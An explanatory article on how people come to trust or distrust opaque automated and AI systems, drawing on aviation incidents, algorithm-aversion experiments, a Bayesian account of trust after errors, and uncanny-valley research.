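# Distrust of opaque AI systems, and how crews and users come to trust them with good reason

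## What it means to trust a system you cannot inspect

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that select information, make decisions or act for them. It is part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it took shape in the 1980s, when computers began to advise operators of complex industrial equipment. Researchers found that operators often accepted advice that was clearly wrong, and that some ignored information they should have acted on. People have made both errors with automated systems ranging from autopilots to artificial intelligence.

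Much of the difficulty comes from opacity, which means that users cannot follow how a system gets from input to action. Most people who depend on a complicated machine face this, whether they ride in a driverless taxi or ask a language model to check a contract. Opacity matters most with an onboard system, one that travels in the same vehicle or habitat as the people who depend on it, because they cannot step outside while somebody investigates.

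The pilots of an Airbus A321 faced this problem on 5 November 2014, while climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. These small vanes measure the angle at which air meets the wing, which stalls if the angle is too steep. To prevent a stall, the flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a threshold, and that threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, the threshold fell below the frozen reading, and the nose went down when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. He pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over and levelled off with the stick fully back. The third sensor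 still worked, but the computers discarded its reading because it disagreed with the other two.

For most of the next hour the commander had to keep pulling back against the nose-down command. The crew found no procedure in the handbook that fitted the problem. Technicians on the ground looked at the sensor values and wrote that two sensors might have frozen, and that switching off one air data unit would perhaps be enough. The crew could leave on a safeguard that seemed to be working against them, or act on this uncertain diagnosis and put the flight controls into a mode with less protection against a stall. Their one piece of independent evidence was that they had checked the airspeed against the handbook's values for pitch and engine power and found it correct. They switched the unit off, the nose-down command stopped, and they landed safely at their destination.

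### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean what the pilots felt about the protection, what they did about it, or whether it deserved their confidence. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work starts from, separates these meanings. Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or acting on its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does the job people give it under stated conditions.

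A widely used definition from management research treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) adopts a similar one. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude because attitudes, which beliefs shape, lead to intentions, and people act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. Anyone who infers trust directly from behaviour will mistake the effects of workload or lack of time for the effects of trust.

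An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver who doubts her satellite navigation but follows it anyway because she does not know the road.

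People's trust in a system can also fail to match its trustworthiness. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew, still trusting it, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People may also refuse to rely on a capable system. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. One worker in the study had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable without those cues. The new equipment may have run the process well, but it had removed the evidence operators used to judge whether the process was running well.

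Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for the two errors: misuse, which is relying on a system more than it deserves, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. They trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a warning catches it every time but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights, crews will hear about a hundred false warnings and one real one. The detector is accurate by most standards, but crews who learn to ignore it are responding to the false warnings they have heard. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people left in charge of it.

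By these definitions, the A321 crew made neither error. The stall protection was acting on false data, so they were right not to rely on it for that hour. If the same pilots had kept distrusting it on every later flight, when the sensors were working, that would have been disuse.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See mainly argue that trust guides people's reliance on a system when its complexity makes full understanding impractical. A person who could trace every step of a computation would have little need to trust it. They group the information that trust draws on into performance, process and purpose.

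Performance is how reliably, predictably and competently the system does its task, now and in the past. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. In the A321, the purpose was clear enough and the performance had just turned bad, but the pilots did not know enough about the process. Nobody had told them that two vanes frozen at the same angle, combined with rising speed, would trigger the protection.

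A long run of good behaviour suggests that a system's mechanism is sound, and someone who understands the mechanism can estimate how the system will behave in new conditions. Users of an opaque system cannot make the second inference. They have its record and a statement of what it is intended to do, but no knowledge of how it works to connect the two. Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be volatile, which may be why confidence in an opaque system can seem solid for months and then collapse within hours.

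Trust between people often starts with predictability and grows towards something like faith, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen how it performed. A new crew is in much the same position, because it is briefed on a system before it has any experience with it.

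Trust and use then reinforce each other. A crew that distrusts a system leaves it off, so never sees how it performs and has no reason to change its mind. This problem is worse when the crew can judge a system only by giving it control. An operator can watch a system that highlights possible targets without acting on its suggestions, but can learn how an automatic pump controller performs only by letting it run the pump. The automatic recovery system on the F-16 fighter is an extreme case, since it flies the aircraft only when a crash is imminent. High trust can also go uncorrected, because people monitor a trusted system less often and may miss its occasional faults.

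Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by observing what people do. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how finely trust reflects differences in capability. A pilot who trusts a device that fails one time in ten about as much as one that fails one time in a thousand has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. The A321 crew needed high specificity because they had to doubt the stall protection, at that time and with those sensors, while continuing to depend on the rest of a computer-flown aircraft.

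Trust also depends on the person. Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in automation*, reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. Situational trust varies with circumstances; Pearson and colleagues (2016), for example, designed an experiment around workload and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from a person's knowledge of the system and experience with it.

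People with trusting temperaments are not necessarily worse at noticing when automation fails. In one study that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Workload seems to matter more. People who only had to monitor the automation caught almost every failure, while those who also had other tasks missed many. Only the learned layer of trust responds to facts about the particular system, so a high average score on a trust questionnaire may reflect the crew's temperament, or a quiet shift, more than it reflects the machine.

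### Where opacity comes from

A system may be opaque because someone has kept its workings from the user, because the user lacks the training to follow them, or because they are too complex for anyone to follow, and each cause has a different remedy.

Secrecy is, in principle, the easiest cause of opacity to remove. A maker may withhold details to protect a product, or may not have thought that crews needed them. The A321 case looks like the latter, and nothing in the BFU account suggests concealment. The protection ran on conventional software, and the manufacturer's engineers could reconstruct what had happened almost second by second. On 8 December, less than five weeks after the flight, Airbus described the failure to all operators of the aircraft family and told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if it occurred. The European regulator made the procedure compulsory the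 next day. After that disclosure, a crew that met the fault could recognise it, although vanes could still freeze and Airbus described the procedure as provisional.

A system can also be opaque because the user lacks the training to understand the information available about it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that matching trust to a system is largely a learning problem, because users need a working idea of what it can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. Much current teaching does not give them this. They cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, in which almost 60 per cent of the entries on supervised learning (training a model from labelled examples) had pupils do no more than use a model without knowing it, press buttons or apply a finished model. They also cite evidence that knowing more about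 AI tends to lower trust in black-box systems. An organisation that trains its crew to increase their trust may therefore see it fall, which is a good result if they had trusted the system too much.

Complexity is the hard case, because in a learned system no engineer writes the rule that connects input to action. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the rule, so far as there is one, is spread across those numbers. If the maker published them all, the crew would still not understand how the system works. The maker may not understand it much better. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, warns that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

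Disclosure and training still help with learned systems. Even if a vendor's engineers cannot explain their own secret model, disclosure would show what data went into it, how it did in tests and where it is known to fail. A trained user can interpret that evidence. But neither disclosure nor training reveals how the model reaches its outputs, so trust in a learned system has to depend more on performance and purpose than trust in the A321's software did.

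### Justified trust

Suppose two astronauts have equal confidence in a diagnostic assistant, and that confidence matches how reliable it is. One is confident because they have studied its test results and used it through a season of simulated faults. The other is confident because they like the interface, so their confidence is well calibrated only by luck. If an update makes the assistant worse and new test results show it, only the first astronaut's confidence will drop.

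Justified trust is trust that rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if that evidence changed. Mehrotra and colleagues surveyed 65 papers and found separate and overlapping definitions of appropriate, calibrated, warranted and justified trust. Their term "warranted trust", meaning trust caused by a system's trustworthiness, comes closest to justified trust as defined here. They reserve "justified" for behaviour that suits the system. One definition of warranted trust in their survey can be tested by changing how well the system can do what it promises and seeing whether the user's trust changes with it. They allow that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and give the example of a shopper who believes a website because it looks polished.

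According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), it is rational to defer to an AI system when it has demonstrated its reliability, the question falls within its domain and its limits are disclosed. If any of these conditions is missing, a user who distrusts the system does so with good reason and not out of prejudice. The system may have a poor record, for example, or its training data may be undisclosed.

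This leaves systems that are good but unproven. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* quotes a definition under which an entity is trustworthy only if sufficient evidence supports the claim that it is. It seems clearer to say that an unproven system may already be trustworthy, although nobody yet has grounds to think so. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction. A system can be accurate but not trusted because the available tools cannot establish its accuracy, and an inaccurate system can be trusted on incomplete evidence. A crew that declines to use a good but unproven system is guilty of disuse in the strict sense, though it is hard to blame them.

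### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that this misuses the word "trust", which on their view involves confidence in another's goodwill. We can only rely on something that has no will. Someone whose ladder breaks has misjudged it, but hasn't been betrayed as they might feel they had been by a friend who broke a promise. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African relational ethics, takes up an argument by Durán and Pozzi that trust needs something beyond reliability, such as moral commitment or responsibility. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) likewise holds that trust in AI carries a moral expectation that talk of performance leaves out.

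Lee and See concede much of this. Loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, and automation, they write, "lacks intentionality". They also describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions, and trust dropped quickly in both when performance declined. But how participants thought other people saw them also affected their decision to delegate to the supposed human, and not their decision to delegate to the machine. The attitude people take towards a machine seems similar to trust between people but narrower, because it lacks the mutual part.

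Even if the objectors are right that "trust" is the wrong word, the A321's pilots still have to decide what to do about the air data unit. Calling their attitude confidence or expectation does not change whether the evidence supports relying on the protection. None of the conditions in *Epistemic Deference to AI* mentions goodwill. "Trust" in the thin sense defined earlier is a convenient name for an attitude that demonstrably affects what crews do, and it does not imply that the machine cares about them.

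The objection holds in one respect. A machine cannot be held responsible for a failure, and people who ask whether they can trust it are often asking who will be. Lee and See write that automation embodies the intentions of its designers, and designers have motives, as do airlines and regulators. They can withhold news of a fault or publish it within five weeks, so a crew judging a system's purpose has good reason to ask which its maker usually does.

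## Why people turn against a machine after seeing it err

Seeing a machine fail is a reason to trust it less. How much less depends on the kind of failure, how long the machine had worked without one, and how well the alternative performs. Psychologists have found that people often lose more trust than this evidence justifies, and then rely on a person who does the job worse. They use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing human judgement over a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

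Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. By "algorithm" they meant any formula or rule that turns evidence into a forecast, so most of their examples are far simpler than today's AI. Decades earlier, in 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl had found that formulas did better than human forecasters in a review of 20 studies. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour, and the formulas beat the human judges by 10 per cent on average. Yet people still preferred human judges. Writers had suggested many reasons for this, but almost nobody had tested them.

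### The forecasting experiments

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read details from past students' real applications, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how each student had ranked among classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career success. A statistical model also forecast each student's rank from the same details. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built the model from the records of hundreds of students.

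One group of participants then saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. Another group made its own 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The next stage covered ten more students and paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. Before it began, all participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten students.

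Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves.

The researchers found the same pattern when they asked people online to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They found the pattern again when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain it. Pride may still contribute, since people seemed readier to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

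Across the five experiments, 741 people watched both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first airline experiment, with 410 people, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues had also seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear but modest effect. Among people in the repeat who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63 per cent of those who had not watched it bet on it, against 55 per cent of those who had.

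### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found the opposite tendency. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes a 2019 finding by Logg and colleagues, called algorithm appreciation, that people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a person. They are often more confident in the advice too, though they have little idea how the algorithm works.

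The findings of aversion and appreciation conflict less than their names suggest, because some participants in the aversion experiments also favoured the model. Business-school participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence at 3.04 out of 5 in the model and 2.70 in themselves. Among participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own, the ratings were 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. People seem to start out favouring the machine and lose that preference when they see it make mistakes. Most of those who were equally confident in both then bet on the human.

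*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field concerned. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result. A trained crew may therefore resist a system that would improve their performance. Expertise can also help, since experts are more likely than novices to examine a system's output before deciding whether to rely on it.

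Aversion also depends on the task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites work by Castelo and colleagues linking aversion to subjective or emotional tasks, and work by Longoni and colleagues linking it to high-risk decisions. In a survey about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, one respondent said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in fields they did not know. People have good reason to demand more evidence when they cannot check an answer and a mistake would seriously harm them.

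That survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), suggests that errors do not turn most users of language models against them. Of the respondents, 49 per cent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known about hallucinations until they saw an example in the survey. Another respondent had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. These answers are self-reported and may not match how people behave.

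*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would bid to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. In the study, 577 American adults each saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written request, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five.

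More errors did reduce reliance, but not by much. Someone who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep up its demonstrated success rate would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write the requests themselves, so they may have allowed for their own mistakes. Even so, they paid only 6 cents less for a tool that failed half the time than for one that failed a tenth of the time, when the difference in success rates justified paying 20 cents less. They seem to have undervalued the good tool and barely distinguished it from the bad one, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See warned about. The experiment offered no human alternative, so it does not contradict the earlier work, but it does show that people can react too weakly to errors as well as too strongly.

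Language models show some of the same bias. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models express less trust in algorithms than in human experts when asked about trust. They presumably picked this up from human writing. An organisation that asks a language model whether to adopt an automated system should not treat the answer as neutral.

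### Why a machine's errors count for more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. In their large airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how well they and the model would do. The averages below show the estimates of people who had seen no forecasts, the estimates of people who had seen both sets of forecasts, and the actual results.

| | Expected, having seen neither | Expected, having seen both | Actual |
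|---|---|---|---|
| Model: exact ranks out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Human: exact ranks out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model: average error in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Human: average error in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

At first, people greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right, but they overestimated themselves by an even larger proportion. Experience cut both estimates by about half. Watching the model therefore gave people a more accurate view of how often it was exactly right, but a less accurate view of its average error. Those who had watched both the model and the human forecaster estimated the human's average error almost exactly and overestimated the model's by about half.

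These figures show that participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This rules out one version of the explanation, that people choose a human because only a human might get the answer exactly right. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had watched the model also rated its performance as close to what they had expected, near the middle of a scale from much worse to much better. High expectations probably contribute to aversion, but people who held the model and themselves to the same standard would still have bet on the model.

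Another explanation is that people judge a machine as they would a person, and so take an error on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. If a navigator misreads a clock, colleagues will doubt the rest of the navigator's work, because people who can do hard things can usually do easy ones. This is not true of modern AI, which may miscount the letters in a common word and still summarise a long document well. Researchers call this uneven pattern of ability the jagged frontier.

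Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed on an "easy" task than on a hard one. They tested whether this also changes what people do by placing the errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants bid 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy errors did lower their opinion of how useful AI would be to them, so the effect on attitudes has more support than the effect on reliance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it, just as they accept that a calculator cannot hold a conversation.

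People may also dislike handing over a decision they cannot then change. In the original experiments, anyone who chose the model had to accept all its forecasts unchanged. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three further studies with paid forecasts and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Designers can act on this finding more easily than on the others, but people may make good forecasts worse by changing them.

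Asking users to correct a system's errors can also lower their trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked whether the system was right, while others also moved the boxes to where they belonged. Those who moved the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not they believed it was learning from their corrections. All the participants thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

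The researchers repeated the study with a system that sorted texts by topic, and participants adjusted a list of the most relevant words. Which words matter most is partly a matter of taste, and this time making adjustments did not reduce trust. Participants even thought the system was improving when it was not. Moving a misplaced box forces a person to look closely at a mistake, whereas editing a word list fits the system to the person's own view. A crew that spends its shifts correcting obvious errors may therefore come to underrate a system that is mostly right.

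The remaining explanation is that people feel they understand how a colleague decides, because they can ask for reasons and imagine themselves in the colleague's place. They don't feel this about an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* cites Cadario and colleagues' finding that people often avoid algorithms because they see them as black boxes, even when the algorithms produce better outcomes. But a colleague's judgement is opaque too, and the reasons people give for a decision may not be what produced it.

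Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask participants how well they understood either forecaster, but one of their results fits this account. When the alternative to the model was a stranger, participants on average rated the stranger as better at detecting exceptions, learning from mistakes and improving with practice. About half of them had seen none of the stranger's forecasts, so they were crediting an unknown person with the abilities they assume people have. In the business-school task, human forecasts correlated with the true results at only 0.16, compared with 0.53 for the model's.

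### How far trust should fall

A simple calculation gives a standard for judging these reactions. Suppose a diagnostic assistant has made 200 calls and all were correct. Suppose too that the crew began with a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any calls they considered every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If each call has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then after *n* calls with *k* errors the expected error rate is

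(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 200 correct calls, the estimated chance that the next call is wrong is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. If that call is wrong, the estimate for the following one rises to 2/203, or about 1 per cent.

The expected error rate has doubled, so a crew member who says that the assistant now looks twice as bad is right. It still looks likely to be correct 99 times in 100. If the alternative is a human diagnostician who errs on 3 per cent of calls, the crew should keep using the assistant. The human would become the better choice only if the assistant made six errors in a row after its 200 successes. A crew that switches to the human after one error shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

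All this assumes that the calls are alike. Suppose instead that the vehicle has just landed somewhere dusty, that the wrong call was the first one made with a dust-blocked sensor, and that from now on one call in 20 will involve such a sensor. The 200 successes are little evidence about those calls. The assistant has made one such call and got it wrong, so the same formula gives an expected error rate of 2/3, or 67 per cent, for them. Over all future calls, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.5 per cent plus 0.05 × 67 per cent, or about 3.8 per cent. The human is now the better choice overall, but it would be better still to use the assistant for ordinary calls and the human for the dusty ones.

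One error can therefore justify a small or a large loss of trust, depending on whether it was an isolated slip or the first sign of a whole class of failures. The A321 crew had seen the second kind of error. Their stall protection would stay unreliable for as long as the vanes were frozen, and a long record of normal flights gave them no reason to trust it in that condition.

People have some reason to judge software more harshly than a colleague. A person who makes a mistake may be more careful next time, while an unchanged program may well repeat its mistake in the same circumstances. A flaw in one copy is also present in every other copy, so a single failure can be evidence of a problem across a whole fleet. Participants reasonably rated humans as better than fixed formulas at learning from mistakes. But that does not justify their bets against the model, because its errors in those experiments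 were ordinary forecasting errors, already included in a record that was better than their own.

### A helicopter crew that turned to the autopilot too late

In a vehicle, relying too little on a capable system can be fatal. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a presentation by US Air Force and Army researchers, gives the example of the loss of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter off Florida on 10 March 2015, which killed all 11 people on board. According to the presentation, the crew set up the automatic hover, which can hold the helicopter over one spot, but did not engage it until far too late.

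The military investigation largely supports that sequence. The helicopter flew into fog over dark water at night, and both pilots soon lost their sense of how it was moving. It flew backwards for about 20 seconds, and when the pilot in command announced a turn to the east, he was turning north. He handed the controls to the co-pilot about a minute and a half after the first signs of trouble and took them back eight seconds later. The co-pilot suggested the autopilot only after that, about 17 seconds before impact. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015), which draws on the investigation file, reports that the autopilot did not work because the helicopter was already "outside the required flight parameters".

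The investigators, however, blamed spatial disorientation rather than distrust. They found that the crew had contributed to it by flying in weather below the permitted minimum and by communicating poorly, and they recommended refresher training in weather rules, disorientation and crew coordination. Brill and colleagues ask why the crew was reluctant to use the automation, but they offer no evidence from the cockpit of any reluctance. The pilot in command seems not to have realised at first that he was disoriented, so he would have had no reason to call for help. The crew may also have lacked practice with the system. The helicopter had flown only about 60 hours, and the co-pilot had logged 13 hours with night-vision goggles in that model.

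The accident is better evidence of the consequences of late reliance than of its causes. An autopilot that works only within certain limits cannot serve as a last resort, because the aircraft may be outside those limits by the time a crew is desperate enough to try it. Crews need to know beforehand when to engage it, and to have done so often enough that it does not feel risky.

The investigators found a problem that night with the crews' trust in a person rather than a machine. The pilot in command had more than 6,000 flight hours, and neither helicopter's crew challenged his decision to fly in that weather. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators said this was probably because of the crews' "high respect and over-confidence" in his decisions and flying.

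## Unease at machines that seem to think or outperform their colleagues

People can feel uneasy about a machine that has made no mistakes. They may find a robot's face creepy, or feel disturbed when a program expresses sympathy. Some become discouraged when a machine does their job better than they can. Psychologists have studied this unease mainly through the uncanny valley, an idea about how robots look that they later extended to machines that seem to have minds.

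### The uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 in a short essay for an obscure Japanese journal. The authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), describes a graph of affinity, roughly how warmly people feel towards a thing, against human likeness. An industrial robot arm is near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first peak. The curve drops below zero for things that are almost human, then rises to a second peak, where healthy people are.

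Mori's example from the bottom of the uncanny valley was a prosthetic hand with veins and fingernails, which people take for real until they shake it and find it cold and limp. He thought movement would make this unease stronger. One robot built for the 1970 exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile turned creepy at half speed. He advised designers to stop at the first peak, before the valley, and make things that were likeable and plainly artificial.

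Mori offered no experiments, and later research supports a dip better than it supports his curve. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, combined 247 results from 72 studies and found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. But the strongest effects came from studies that distorted pictures of faces, and people dislike distorted faces even when no robot is involved.

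*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) covers 49 studies in which 3,556 participants met real robots in person or saw them in pictures or videos. People liked the robots more as the robots' human likeness increased from slight to moderate. Too few of the robots were very humanlike to show whether liking then falls. Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but not reliably more or less likeable.

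Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots. Commenters used words such as "creepy" and "scary" more often for very humanlike robots, but the uncanny valley pattern appeared only for facial features. A nearly human face can evidently disturb people. Mori also thought that this unease fades as the likeness becomes complete, but that is much less certain.

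### From looks to minds

If the uncanny valley were only about appearance, it would have little to do with flight computers or language models, which have no faces. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that humanlike robots are unnerving because their looks lead people to see a mind in them. They divided the mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel), and expected experience to be the disturbing part.

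Their first experiment used Kaspar, a robot with a childlike face. They recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls, and each watched a 12-second video that showed either the face or only the wiring at the back. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. Those who saw the face also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. Both averages were close to "not at all" uneasy, so the effect was small in absolute terms.

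In the second experiment, which didn't use a face, forty-five people read about an imaginary supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One version of the text described it as a normal but very powerful computer, another said it had self-control and could plan ahead, and a third said it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

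In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. Their unease averaged 1.88 when the text described him as normal, 1.98 when it said he could not plan and 2.88 when it said he could not feel. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and are disturbed when either expectation fails.

The samples were small, and participants in the second and third experiments averaged 19 years old. Nobody used the supercomputer, and some of the unease may have come from the oddness of reading about a machine that gets hungry. A machine that plans may also have seemed less unsettling in 2012 than it does now. *The uncanny of mind in a machine* (2020) found that robots that could feel were the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and then simple tools.

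In Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), 92 participants watched the same recorded scene between two digital characters in virtual reality. According to ZME Science, the characters complained about the heat, the woman said she was annoyed at a friend who was late, and the man sympathised. Stein and Ohler told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that computers did. They also varied whether the conversation was presented as scripted or spontaneous.

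Participants found the scene eeriest when they believed that computers were producing the conversation by themselves. This belief did not significantly affect how humanlike or attractive they rated the characters, so the eeriness must have come from what they believed about the characters' minds. Stein and Ohler called this an "uncanny valley of mind".

The effect has held up in larger samples. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024), 391 German speakers and 617 Americans read about a robot called Ellix, described either as a tool that followed human instructions or as able to think and feel for itself. On a seven-point scale of eeriness, the thinking and feeling version scored 3.38 in the first experiment, against 1.91 for the tool, and 3.78 against 2.40 in the second. Both of its scores were below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical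 reader was mildly uneasy at most. Because Ellix gained thought and feeling together, the experiments cannot show which of them mattered.

The evidence is less consistent when people meet a character themselves. Ratajczyk ran a virtual-reality experiment that varied how a character looked and whether participants believed a person or an AI controlled it. The character's appearance changed how eerie it seemed, but participants' belief about who or what controlled it had no reliable effect by itself. People may react more strongly to the idea of a machine with feelings when they are only reading about it or watching it.

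### What causes the unease

One explanation is that people are uneasy when they are unsure what kind of thing they are dealing with, but two studies count against it. Ratajczyk cites an early version by Ernst Jentsch, who wrote in 1906 that life-size machines performing complicated tasks can make people uneasy, especially when they seem genuine. If uncertainty is the cause, a system with no face or body should disturb people only while they can't tell whether it is a person or a program, as might happen on the telephone. However, Gray and Wegner's participants knew that the Delta-Cray was a computer, and Stein and Ohler's were most uneasy when they had been told that the characters were autonomous programs.

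Some of the effect seems to come from vision alone. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested predictions from nine classes of theory on 136 people. The results favoured configural processing, in which people see a face as a whole arrangement and notice when its parts are slightly out of place. This could explain why an android looks creepy, but not why people feel uneasy about a voice or a screen of text.

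If people are uneasy because a machine seems to have feelings, its wording matters more than its body. A diagnostic assistant should bother nobody when it reports that two sensors disagree, but it should unsettle people if it says it is worried. A system that plans brilliantly but never mentions emotion should cause little unease. This last prediction fits the Delta-Cray results, but it fits less well with the 2020 finding that planning robots were eerier than tools.

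Stein and Ohler suggest that people feel a threat to human distinctiveness, the belief that certain abilities set humans apart. If so, people should feel uneasy about any system that masters such an ability, including one that silently produces proofs, and those who believe strongly in human uniqueness should be affected more. Ratajczyk found some support for this in a virtual café, where people with stronger beliefs in human uniqueness rated the most uncanny of four characters as eerier than other participants did.

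Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that these machines unsettle people by threatening human uniqueness. Grundke and colleagues expected believers in a single God, who may see humanity as specially created, to react more strongly to a robot with a mind than to a tool, but neither experiment showed this. Gray and Wegner also mention evidence that monkeys react similarly to near-realistic faces, though monkeys presumably don't believe that humans are unique.

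The remaining explanation for this unease is that people cannot predict or stop the machine. In *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), 125 people met a virtual character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These are correlations, so disliking the system may have made people feel less in control.

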